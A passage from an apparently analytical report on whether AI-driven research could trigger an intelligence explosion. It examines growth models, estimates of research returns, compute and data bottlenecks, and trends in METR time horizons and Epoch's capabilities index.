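Ord turned this reasoning into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let A be the capability after each round. A reaches infinity on a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

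1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
2. A eventually exceeds every finite level if the rounds continue for ever.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner could complete infinitely many steps. It requires the total length of the rounds to be finite, which is not guaranteed just because each round is shorter than the last. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round improves A enormously. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the rounds shorten only slightly faster, but they add up to about 101 years. There would then be a singularity even if the nth round added only 1/n to A, because the total of these shrinking gains still grows without limit.

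The usual equation, dA/dt = kA^p, hides the first condition because it assumes that every improvement, however small, immediately helps to produce the next. All its super-exponential solutions therefore end in a singularity. Real AI research proceeds in steps, some of which take months, so Ord regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal case.

A minimum generation time matters much less for the tenfold speed-up. Suppose the pace of research in Chan and colleagues' example changed only when a new system took over. The pace would be ten times today's after about 18 months if that happened every three months, and would pass that level after two years if it happened every six months.

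*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a model in which improvements take time to feed back into research. The model describes this feedback loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. The number compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder the remaining research has become. When it is above 1, an extra improvement leads to larger ones. In the simplest version of the standard model, it equals r. If the reproduction number is 1.4 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of a small extra improvement can grow by at most about 40% every six months. More money and researchers bring the loop closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number can raise the limit.

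Burtsev's number also allows for human review and other obstacles, since an improvement counts only to the extent that it survives testing and reaches the next system. The number can apply to a whole industry as well as to one company. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other company. Neither company could sustain the acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. This fits Hanson's view that innovations spread between organisations, although here the spreading helps produce an acceleration.

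### The phases of an explosion

Ord expects that if an intelligence explosion did happen, growth would change form several times. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement becomes shorter, so the growth rate rises and growth is super-exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches some ceiling, making the whole curve an S-curve.

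This sequence assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. If that factor were two and the rounds shortened from a year to a month, the doubling time would fall from a year to a month and then stay there until capability approached its ceiling. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear.

Ord's account also weakens an argument from the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI should either fizzle out or explode, because anything in between would require an unlikely balance. This is true in the standard equation, where growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1. But a minimum generation time can produce fast exponential growth even when r is not exactly 1.

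The ceiling could be far below the greatest possible intelligence. Silicon chips or neural networks may have limits that another technology would not share, and a system can learn little about subjects on which nobody has collected data. Ord criticises writers who assume an explosion would end with perfectly rational or nearly all-knowing machines. Burtsev also argues that acceleration can be strong but temporary. As the improvements available within one approach run out, the reproduction number falls below 1 until a new approach provides more.

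### Why measurements cannot settle whether growth will explode

It might seem that researchers could measure the growth exponent today and see whether it is above 1. Ord shows why this would not reveal whether a singularity lies ahead. If progress at level A has speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time from today's level A₀ to infinity is therefore:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

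A singularity occurs if this total is finite. Any measurement covers a limited range of A, which adds only a finite amount of time, so whether the total is finite always depends on values of A that nobody has observed. Progress could later slow down or speed up, however fast it looks now. This supports Thorstad's objection to the example of Turing, but it is equally an objection to sceptics who infer from a recent slowdown that an explosion is impossible.

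Some kinds of growth are also very hard to tell apart. Under the equation dA/dt = A log A, growth is super-exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. If the logarithm is raised to any power above 1, even 1.01, there is a singularity. No measurement of AI is precise enough to separate these cases. The ordinary equation has a similar problem near its threshold. If the first doubling takes a year, the fourth takes 13.3 months when p is 0.95 and 10.8 months when p is 1.05, a difference that one delayed product launch could conceal.

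Whether progress appears to become infinite also depends on how it is measured. If a machine stopped failing, its average running time before failure would become infinite, but the percentage of tasks it completes would only reach 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model never failed at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were, but it could still be poor at other kinds of work.

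Measurements are more useful for predicting the next few doublings than for predicting whether growth will become infinite. A growth exponent above 1 is some evidence that progress will soon speed up, especially if the exponent has been stable. Rapid progress alone is not evidence of this, because a company can improve its systems quickly by hiring people and buying computers. Burtsev adds that people could also miss real acceleration, because a loop that has just passed its threshold may speed up too slowly at first for anyone to notice. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how much faster the loop could still become.

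### Loops through software, chip design and chip production

AI can help improve itself through software or hardware, and each round of improvement can take from seconds to decades. Ord expects the fastest loops, which change only the instructions and tools around a model, to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Training a new model is slower, but it can change almost everything the system does.

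Chip design is slower. AI systems already help with it, and Genewein and colleagues cite improvements to circuits for chips in production. But after finishing a design, a company still has to manufacture the chips, test them and install them in data centres, so a round usually takes at least a year or two. New ways of making chips take longer still. Engineers began work in the 1980s on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which now prints the smallest features on chips, but manufacturers did not adopt it for mass production until around 2019.

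In five years, a loop with three-month rounds could run 20 times, and one with two-year rounds only twice. AI could shorten these rounds, but by different amounts. AI researchers might design a new chip in days, yet they would still need factories, machinery and materials to make it. Genewein and colleagues expect such physical work to dampen the feedback. They note that software research also has delays, because even very fast researchers must wait for the results of large experiments.

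A software loop has to get all its gains from the same computers, and its software will eventually be close to the best those computers can run. A hardware loop is slower, but it partly makes up for this by raising that limit with better or more chips. The chips also increase C in the standard model, so doubling the hardware multiplies the speed of software research by 2^λ.

Feedback can speed up progress even when it is too weak to sustain an acceleration. Suppose that r is 0.8 and hardware grows exponentially. If AI does all the research, the model settles into steady growth in which software doubles r/(1 − r) = 4 times for each doubling of hardware. If human researchers did the work instead and their number grew as fast as the hardware, software would double only 0.8 times for each doubling of hardware. The feedback makes software grow five times as fast, but this growth does not keep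 accelerating, and it would slow down as soon as the hardware stopped growing.

AI could also earn money that companies spend on more chips, which would connect the hardware loop to the rest of the economy. But companies would need time to find customers, raise capital and build power stations. Chan and colleagues consider the software loop more urgent because it avoids these delays. If their tenfold example is roughly right, most of the acceleration could happen before the first AI-designed chip factory opens.

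## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks in research

The estimate that AI research could speed up tenfold in about a year and a half assumes that r stays near 1.4 and that research needs only labour. But the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI systems can expand the research workforce, which would mean that r is below 1. Research may also need something that extra AI researchers cannot supply, such as more computers for experiments.

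### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

The longest records of diminishing returns come from older fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity for several technologies by dividing each technology's yearly growth rate by the number of people researching it. If research productivity stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially, but if it halves, the same growth rate takes twice as many people.

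Companies rarely publish how many people work on each product, so Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average income of university-educated men. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For individual diseases, they counted scientific publications instead.

From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by about 1.5% a year from 1960, while research on better seeds multiplied. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues looked at the number of new drugs that American regulators approved and the years of life that falling death rates saved.

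| Field | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybean seed | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Cotton seed | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14 | 5 |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
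| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

The size of the fall in research productivity depends heavily on what counts as research. If crop research includes work on pesticides and weedkillers, productivity fell by a factor of 12 for corn instead of 52, and it rose for cotton. If cancer research is measured by all publications instead of only clinical trials, productivity fell by a factor of 1.2. The direction is more consistent, with research productivity falling in more than 85% of a separate sample of companies.

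### Objections to how the study measures ideas

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, questions that benchmark. The choice matters far more for chips than for crops. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971, though a much smaller percentage. Crop yields only about doubled, so measuring the gain in bushels instead of percentages would remove a factor of about two from a 52-fold fall in research productivity.

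Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The second question is the right one for a feedback loop because the loop has to sustain a percentage growth rate.

Yields and drug approvals also leave out much of what research achieves. Some crop research aims to make farming less harmful to wildlife, and counts of new drugs give a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation. The figures would overstate the fall in productivity if researchers had turned to goals the study does not measure.

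Incomplete early records could exaggerate the fall too. By this method, Intel's research became 347 times less productive, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by including about 40 firms, some of them long forgotten.

Research effort across the whole economy rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed. This counts against the idea that new fields make up for those that run out of ideas, much as Kurzweil expects new methods to replace exhausted ones. If they did, research productivity would fall in every field but not in the economy as a whole.

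Whether a feedback loop would accelerate depends on r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so r for chips was about 5. For the four crops, the average growth in yields and the growth in seed research imply an r of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but only chips had an r above 1, the threshold for acceleration. Both estimates count spending on equipment as research effort, and Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour increases.

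### Estimates of r for software and AI

Researchers estimate r for software in much the same way. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a third each year, so that efficiency doubles about 1.6 times. If research effort doubles every year, r is 1.6. If effort triples, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 0.8. A modest error in measuring research effort can therefore move r from one side of 1 to the other and reverse the conclusion.

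Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for computer chess in 2024. Eth and Davidson compared growth in efficiency and research effort across several fields in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Ho and Whitfill studied three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Tadepalli collected these estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and added a new one based on the cost of running AI systems.

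| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill's third field was reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. Its range was the widest of the three, from 0.38 to 2.71. The central values for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, and only the range for language models excludes values below 1.

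Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to work on computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including more academic research would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

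The measure of progress is weak too. Chess programs have ratings going back decades, but for the three AI fields Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress. That average mostly reflects the main stage of training and leaves out later improvements, such as teaching a model to use tools. Including them could raise r. But computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some gains that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on that growth. Chan and colleagues warn that, if so, r would be lower on fixed hardware than it was in the past.

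Most estimates also measure efficiency in training models, but the size of an AI workforce depends on efficiency in running them. Tadepalli therefore started from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This implied that efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year. Because the figure came from only a few models, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on training, which lowered the rate to 2.5-fold. The staff of leading AI companies had grown about 2.4-fold a year, so r was just above 1. Efficiency growth could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, and this uncertainty affected the result more than all the model's other inputs combined.

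All these estimates come from research by people, and AI systems doing research may run out of ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR had AI systems speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The systems found cheap improvements at first, but their gains roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The AI result came from a single run, so it is only a first indication.

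### How a small part of the work can limit the whole

Even if r is high, one slow part of the work can limit research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 of them but not the other ten. If AI does those 90 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speedup of only 5.3 times. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, a speedup of 9.2 times. The other ten days remain however fast AI becomes, so the project can never be more than ten times as fast.

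If AI cannot speed up a share h of research work, it can speed up the whole by at most a factor of 1/h, which is 20 when h is 5% and 100 when h is 1%. Research can keep accelerating if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining work, so further acceleration depends on how quickly h shrinks.

The simple formula also assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. In practice, a laboratory could do more of what AI does well and less of what still needs people. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when no task can replace another. In Tadepalli's model, people move to the tasks that AI cannot do, and the limit is:

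(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

When h is 10%, the limit is ten if σ is zero but about 370 if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. That value comes from a model of automation in the wider economy, and nobody has measured σ well for AI research.

Tadepalli built this model because the standard one implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's version, AI has to improve in two ways for acceleration to continue. It must learn to do more kinds of research task, or people become the bottleneck. It must also run on less computing power, or a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more tasks.

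To estimate how fast AI is taking over new tasks, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. In the tests behind this measure, each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. By this estimate, AI was taking over tasks more than three times as fast as the model requires, while running costs were falling barely fast enough. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases, and running costs were the tighter limit in 80%.

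Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The estimate assumes that 96 test tasks are representative of AI research and that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. A short but difficult judgement, such as which research direction to abandon, might still need a person. The model also leaves out the computation needed for experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck.

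### The dispute over computation for experiments

AI researchers learn which ideas work by training models and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% went to final training runs. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers, it would still have the same number of computers for testing their ideas.

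Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's 2024 budget that about two-thirds of research spending goes to computation and one-third to people. Under a common economic formula, these shares also measure how much each input contributes to research. Doubling the research workforce without adding computers would then raise research effort by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Effective returns would be a third of r, so the central estimates of r, 1.26 and 1.89, would fall to 0.42 and 0.63, too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

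That formula lets extra labour partly compensate for a shortage of computers. A stricter one, which Davidson examines in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, caps how much extra labour can speed up progress. With the parameter setting he discusses, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This would rule out a singularity, but a year of progress would still be compressed into about 12 days.

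Whitfill and Wu used data from AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace computation, and two versions of their analysis gave opposite answers. When they counted computation in the ordinary way, labour and computation appeared to be substitutes, so a laboratory short of one could use more of the other. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the two appeared to be strong complements, so a shortage of either would hold back research.

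Both results are possible because computation has become cheaper per calculation, while an experiment close to the size of the largest models has become far more expensive. If laboratories spend a growing share of their budgets on computation, they could be switching to a cheaper input or paying more for one they cannot do without.

The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a useful test needs 1% of a company's computers for a month, the company can run at most 100 such tests a month, however many AI researchers it has. More efficient algorithms would not necessarily help because, as Chan and colleagues note, they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion, so each experiment would still need the same share of the computers.

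However, researchers already use very small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and AI researchers might improve these predictions or design experiments that yield more information per run. AI has also kept progressing despite enormous changes in the ratio of computation to staff. This is good evidence that computation in general does not strictly limit progress, but weaker evidence about large experiments, because the number a company can run has changed much less.

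More past data of the same kind will probably not resolve the question. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

### Training time and data

A round of improvement that depends on training a new model cannot be shorter than the training run. Eth and Davidson reply in Forethought's paper that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training more efficient, so both could become shorter over time. If efficiency doubles, a three-month run could produce the same model in six weeks. But a company that uses the gain to finish sooner cannot also use it to train a better model.

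Data could be a bottleneck even if developers find enough text. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in data, including better filtering of internet text and better material for later training. Filtering is largely a one-off gain, because developers can remove the same bad text only once. Expert demonstrations may also stop helping once a system is better than the experts.

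Ho and Whitfill agree that an explosion could be less likely if data plays a large role, but they do not think this would rule one out. AI systems can check and filter data, write more varied problems and help build the simulated tasks used to train other systems. This argument is strongest for AI research, where a program can quickly test whether a change made training faster.

### Algorithms that help only at large scale

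Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement in performance that remains after they account for growth in computation. If a new model performs as well as an older one that used three times as much computation, they conclude that its algorithms are three times as efficient. The formula is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. Under this formula, a better algorithm helps small and large models by the same factor.

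Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the gains from better algorithms depend on a model's size. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to a 98-fold gain for the largest models and an eightfold gain for small ones. One of the main examples is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which has a much greater advantage over older designs in large models.

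Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms (A) increase capability only while A is smaller than computing power (T). With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. An automated laboratory with fixed hardware could therefore make major discoveries and see no benefit until it had more computers. This limit would not have been visible in past data, because computing power was always growing.

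Such algorithms may also be harder to discover without large computers. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale need the most computation to find and test. This supports the view that useful experiments have to be large.

The reply is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have such computers. A company with a fixed number of computers would have reason to look for different improvements, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but it makes past rates of progress a poor guide to how quickly the company would find those improvements. If progress on fixed hardware were as slow as it has been for small models, and research effort still tripled every year, r would be only about 0.4.

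### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available data into a rough test of whether AI progress could now sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many standard tests. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (gain in ECI from better algorithms) > 1

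The return to research is the r of the standard model, except that research effort here includes computation as well as people. It is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is about 6.5, so a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. The condition therefore holds if the middle number is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

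One more ECI point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, and finding them takes about 15% more research effort. A one-point improvement offsets the extra effort needed for the next one only if it makes research at least 15% more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise the company's research productivity by 15%.

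Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not yet established that AI made software engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, whereas 15% per point would have produced a more than ninefold gain. On these figures, the loop speeds up progress but is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

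The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. It relies on what employees said about their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also comes from users of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Most importantly, it covers only people's work, which is just one input to research. If labour contributes a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, making it four times as productive multiplies total effort by 1.6, or about 3% per point.

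The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Estimates range from 2.5-fold a year for the main stage of training to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research inputs triple each year, the threshold is about 18% at the slower rate and about 7% at the faster one, which is below the estimated gain of about 9%. At the rate Chan and colleagues use, a doubling every 4.5 months, the threshold is also about 9%.

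Research inputs may recently have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems, so outsiders cannot adjust the calculation for this growth. The figure of 6.5 comes from the relationship between computation and ECI scores. It applies to algorithms only if they help models of every size equally, and Gundlach and colleagues found that they do not.

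The gain per point is probably rising, which an average over 16 points does not show. Early language models were almost useless for research, so the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 helped researchers far less than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by only 20%, the last eight would have raised it 3.3-fold, or about 16% per point, which is just above the threshold. Chan and colleagues also judge that the newest systems are probably approaching the level needed for an intelligence explosion.

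### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Even if the loop became strong enough, it might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that help AI find better algorithms from the broad skills that most of the economy needs. The loop requires only the narrow skills, so AI could rapidly become better at programming, mathematics and other tasks whose answers a computer can check, while improving slowly at work such as running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

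Progress on AI research tests might then accelerate dramatically with little effect on economic output. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration of all abilities. However, a system that excelled at improving algorithms could find a way for AI to learn new jobs from very few examples, which would spread progress to many other kinds of work.

Acceleration could also come in short spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost from 100 to 50.5, so training becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. That process may keep improving at an accelerating rate for a while, but its effect on the total shrinks as the other process makes up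 nearly all the cost.

Some improvements also have a low upper limit. If the programs that carry out a model's calculations use half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double their speed. Improving the model's design may yield much larger gains, but testing a new design is slower and more expensive. AI may therefore speed up the easily checked work first and run out of gains there while the harder work still moves at a human pace. Acceleration would resume if AI learned to do the harder work too.

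## Measurements of how fast AI is improving

To judge whether AI can sustain its own acceleration, researchers need to know how fast it is improving and how much each improvement speeds up later research. They measure the rate of improvement mainly with METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Evidence of how much AI speeds up research comes from trials with programmers, AI companies' own figures, and an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026.

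### How METR builds the time horizon

METR records how long human experts take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the experts' times strongly predict whether a model will succeed. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take an expert less than four minutes, but completed fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about four hours.

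For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In simple form it is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes an expert, and s sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is 50%. If s is 1 and h is one hour, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

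The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes, and a model may finish a day's worth of human work in minutes. It applies only to the kinds of task in the test.

### The trend in time horizons

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table combines earlier and later figures from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Its last figure is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). METR changed its tasks during these years, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

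| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about a working week |

In early 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test set and removed flawed ones. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put growth in time horizons on the new version at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computation and could no longer grow so fast. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold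 growth a year.

Some of the earlier speed may come from how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily beyond that. A tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in two years, and nearly three of those doublings fell between two and 30 minutes. However, the horizon also doubled almost five times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra, in little more than a year and a half. All of those doublings were beyond 30 minutes, so this effect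 does not explain them.

### Why capability is getting harder to measure

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, the ends of that interval are more than 14 months of progress apart. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives several reasons for the wide interval. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had only guessed how long a person would need for many of them. The model also completed most of the tasks, and a curve fitted to few failures cannot precisely locate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

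Longer tasks help but are expensive, since timing one expert on a week-long task takes a week of that expert's work. Many long tasks also lack a result that a program can check. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the rest of the title, they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

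The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models mainly on work that a computer can grade, so a time horizon based on such tasks could keep doubling while models improve more slowly at choosing what to research.

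### The shape of the ECI trend

The ECI depends less on any one set of tasks because it combines many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. To join many tests into one scale, Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together. Its formula for a similar index of mathematical ability is:

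P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Results from models tested on both an easy test and a hard one put both tests on the same scale, so Epoch AI can compare models that have no test in common. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

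Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The table shows four of the curves, where y is the score and t is time.

| Curve | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | The pace is constant |
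| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | The pace changes once, then stays constant |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace keeps rising |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite on date t₀ |

Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI also considered a broken line, using a program to find the date of the bend instead of basing it on the type of model. It tested each curve by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had done for the costs of technologies, and judged it mainly by its errors in predicting the six months after the data it was fitted to.

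Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on every measure except WeirdML. The two separate lines forecast best overall, with a jump when reasoning models appeared and then growth two to three times as fast as before. This pattern matches a one-off speed-up, but several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so these data cannot establish whether the faster pace is constant or still rising.

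A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change in pace. The other measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may not extend to all AI capabilities.

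### The same progress on different scales

Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon. The same data would curve steeply upwards if plotted in hours. The choice of scale can make steady growth look like acceleration or even a singularity.

Suppose that a chess program's odds of beating a fixed opponent triple every year. The table ignores draws.

| Year | Rating | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
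|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 to 27 | 4% |
| 1 | 1,191 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,382 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 1,573 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1,763 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 1,954 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 2,145 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won follows an S-curve. Someone who looked only at the share of games won would conclude that progress peaked around year 3. The ECI resembles the rating, because a steady rise in θ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor each year.

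A measure of reliability such as the average number of tasks per failure can reach infinity if a machine stops failing. If a machine fails at 4% of its tasks and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year, it averages 25 tasks per failure at first, then about 33, 50 and 100 in the next three years. After four years it no longer fails, so the average is infinite. The curve is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity, although the success rate has only risen from 96% to 100%.

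A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. It depends partly on how often the model makes fatal mistakes. If a model has a 10% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, its horizon is 6.6 hours. At 5% the horizon is 13.5 hours, and at 1% it is 69 hours. The improvement from 5% to 1% can be described as a fivefold gain in horizon or as a gain of four percentage points in hourly reliability.

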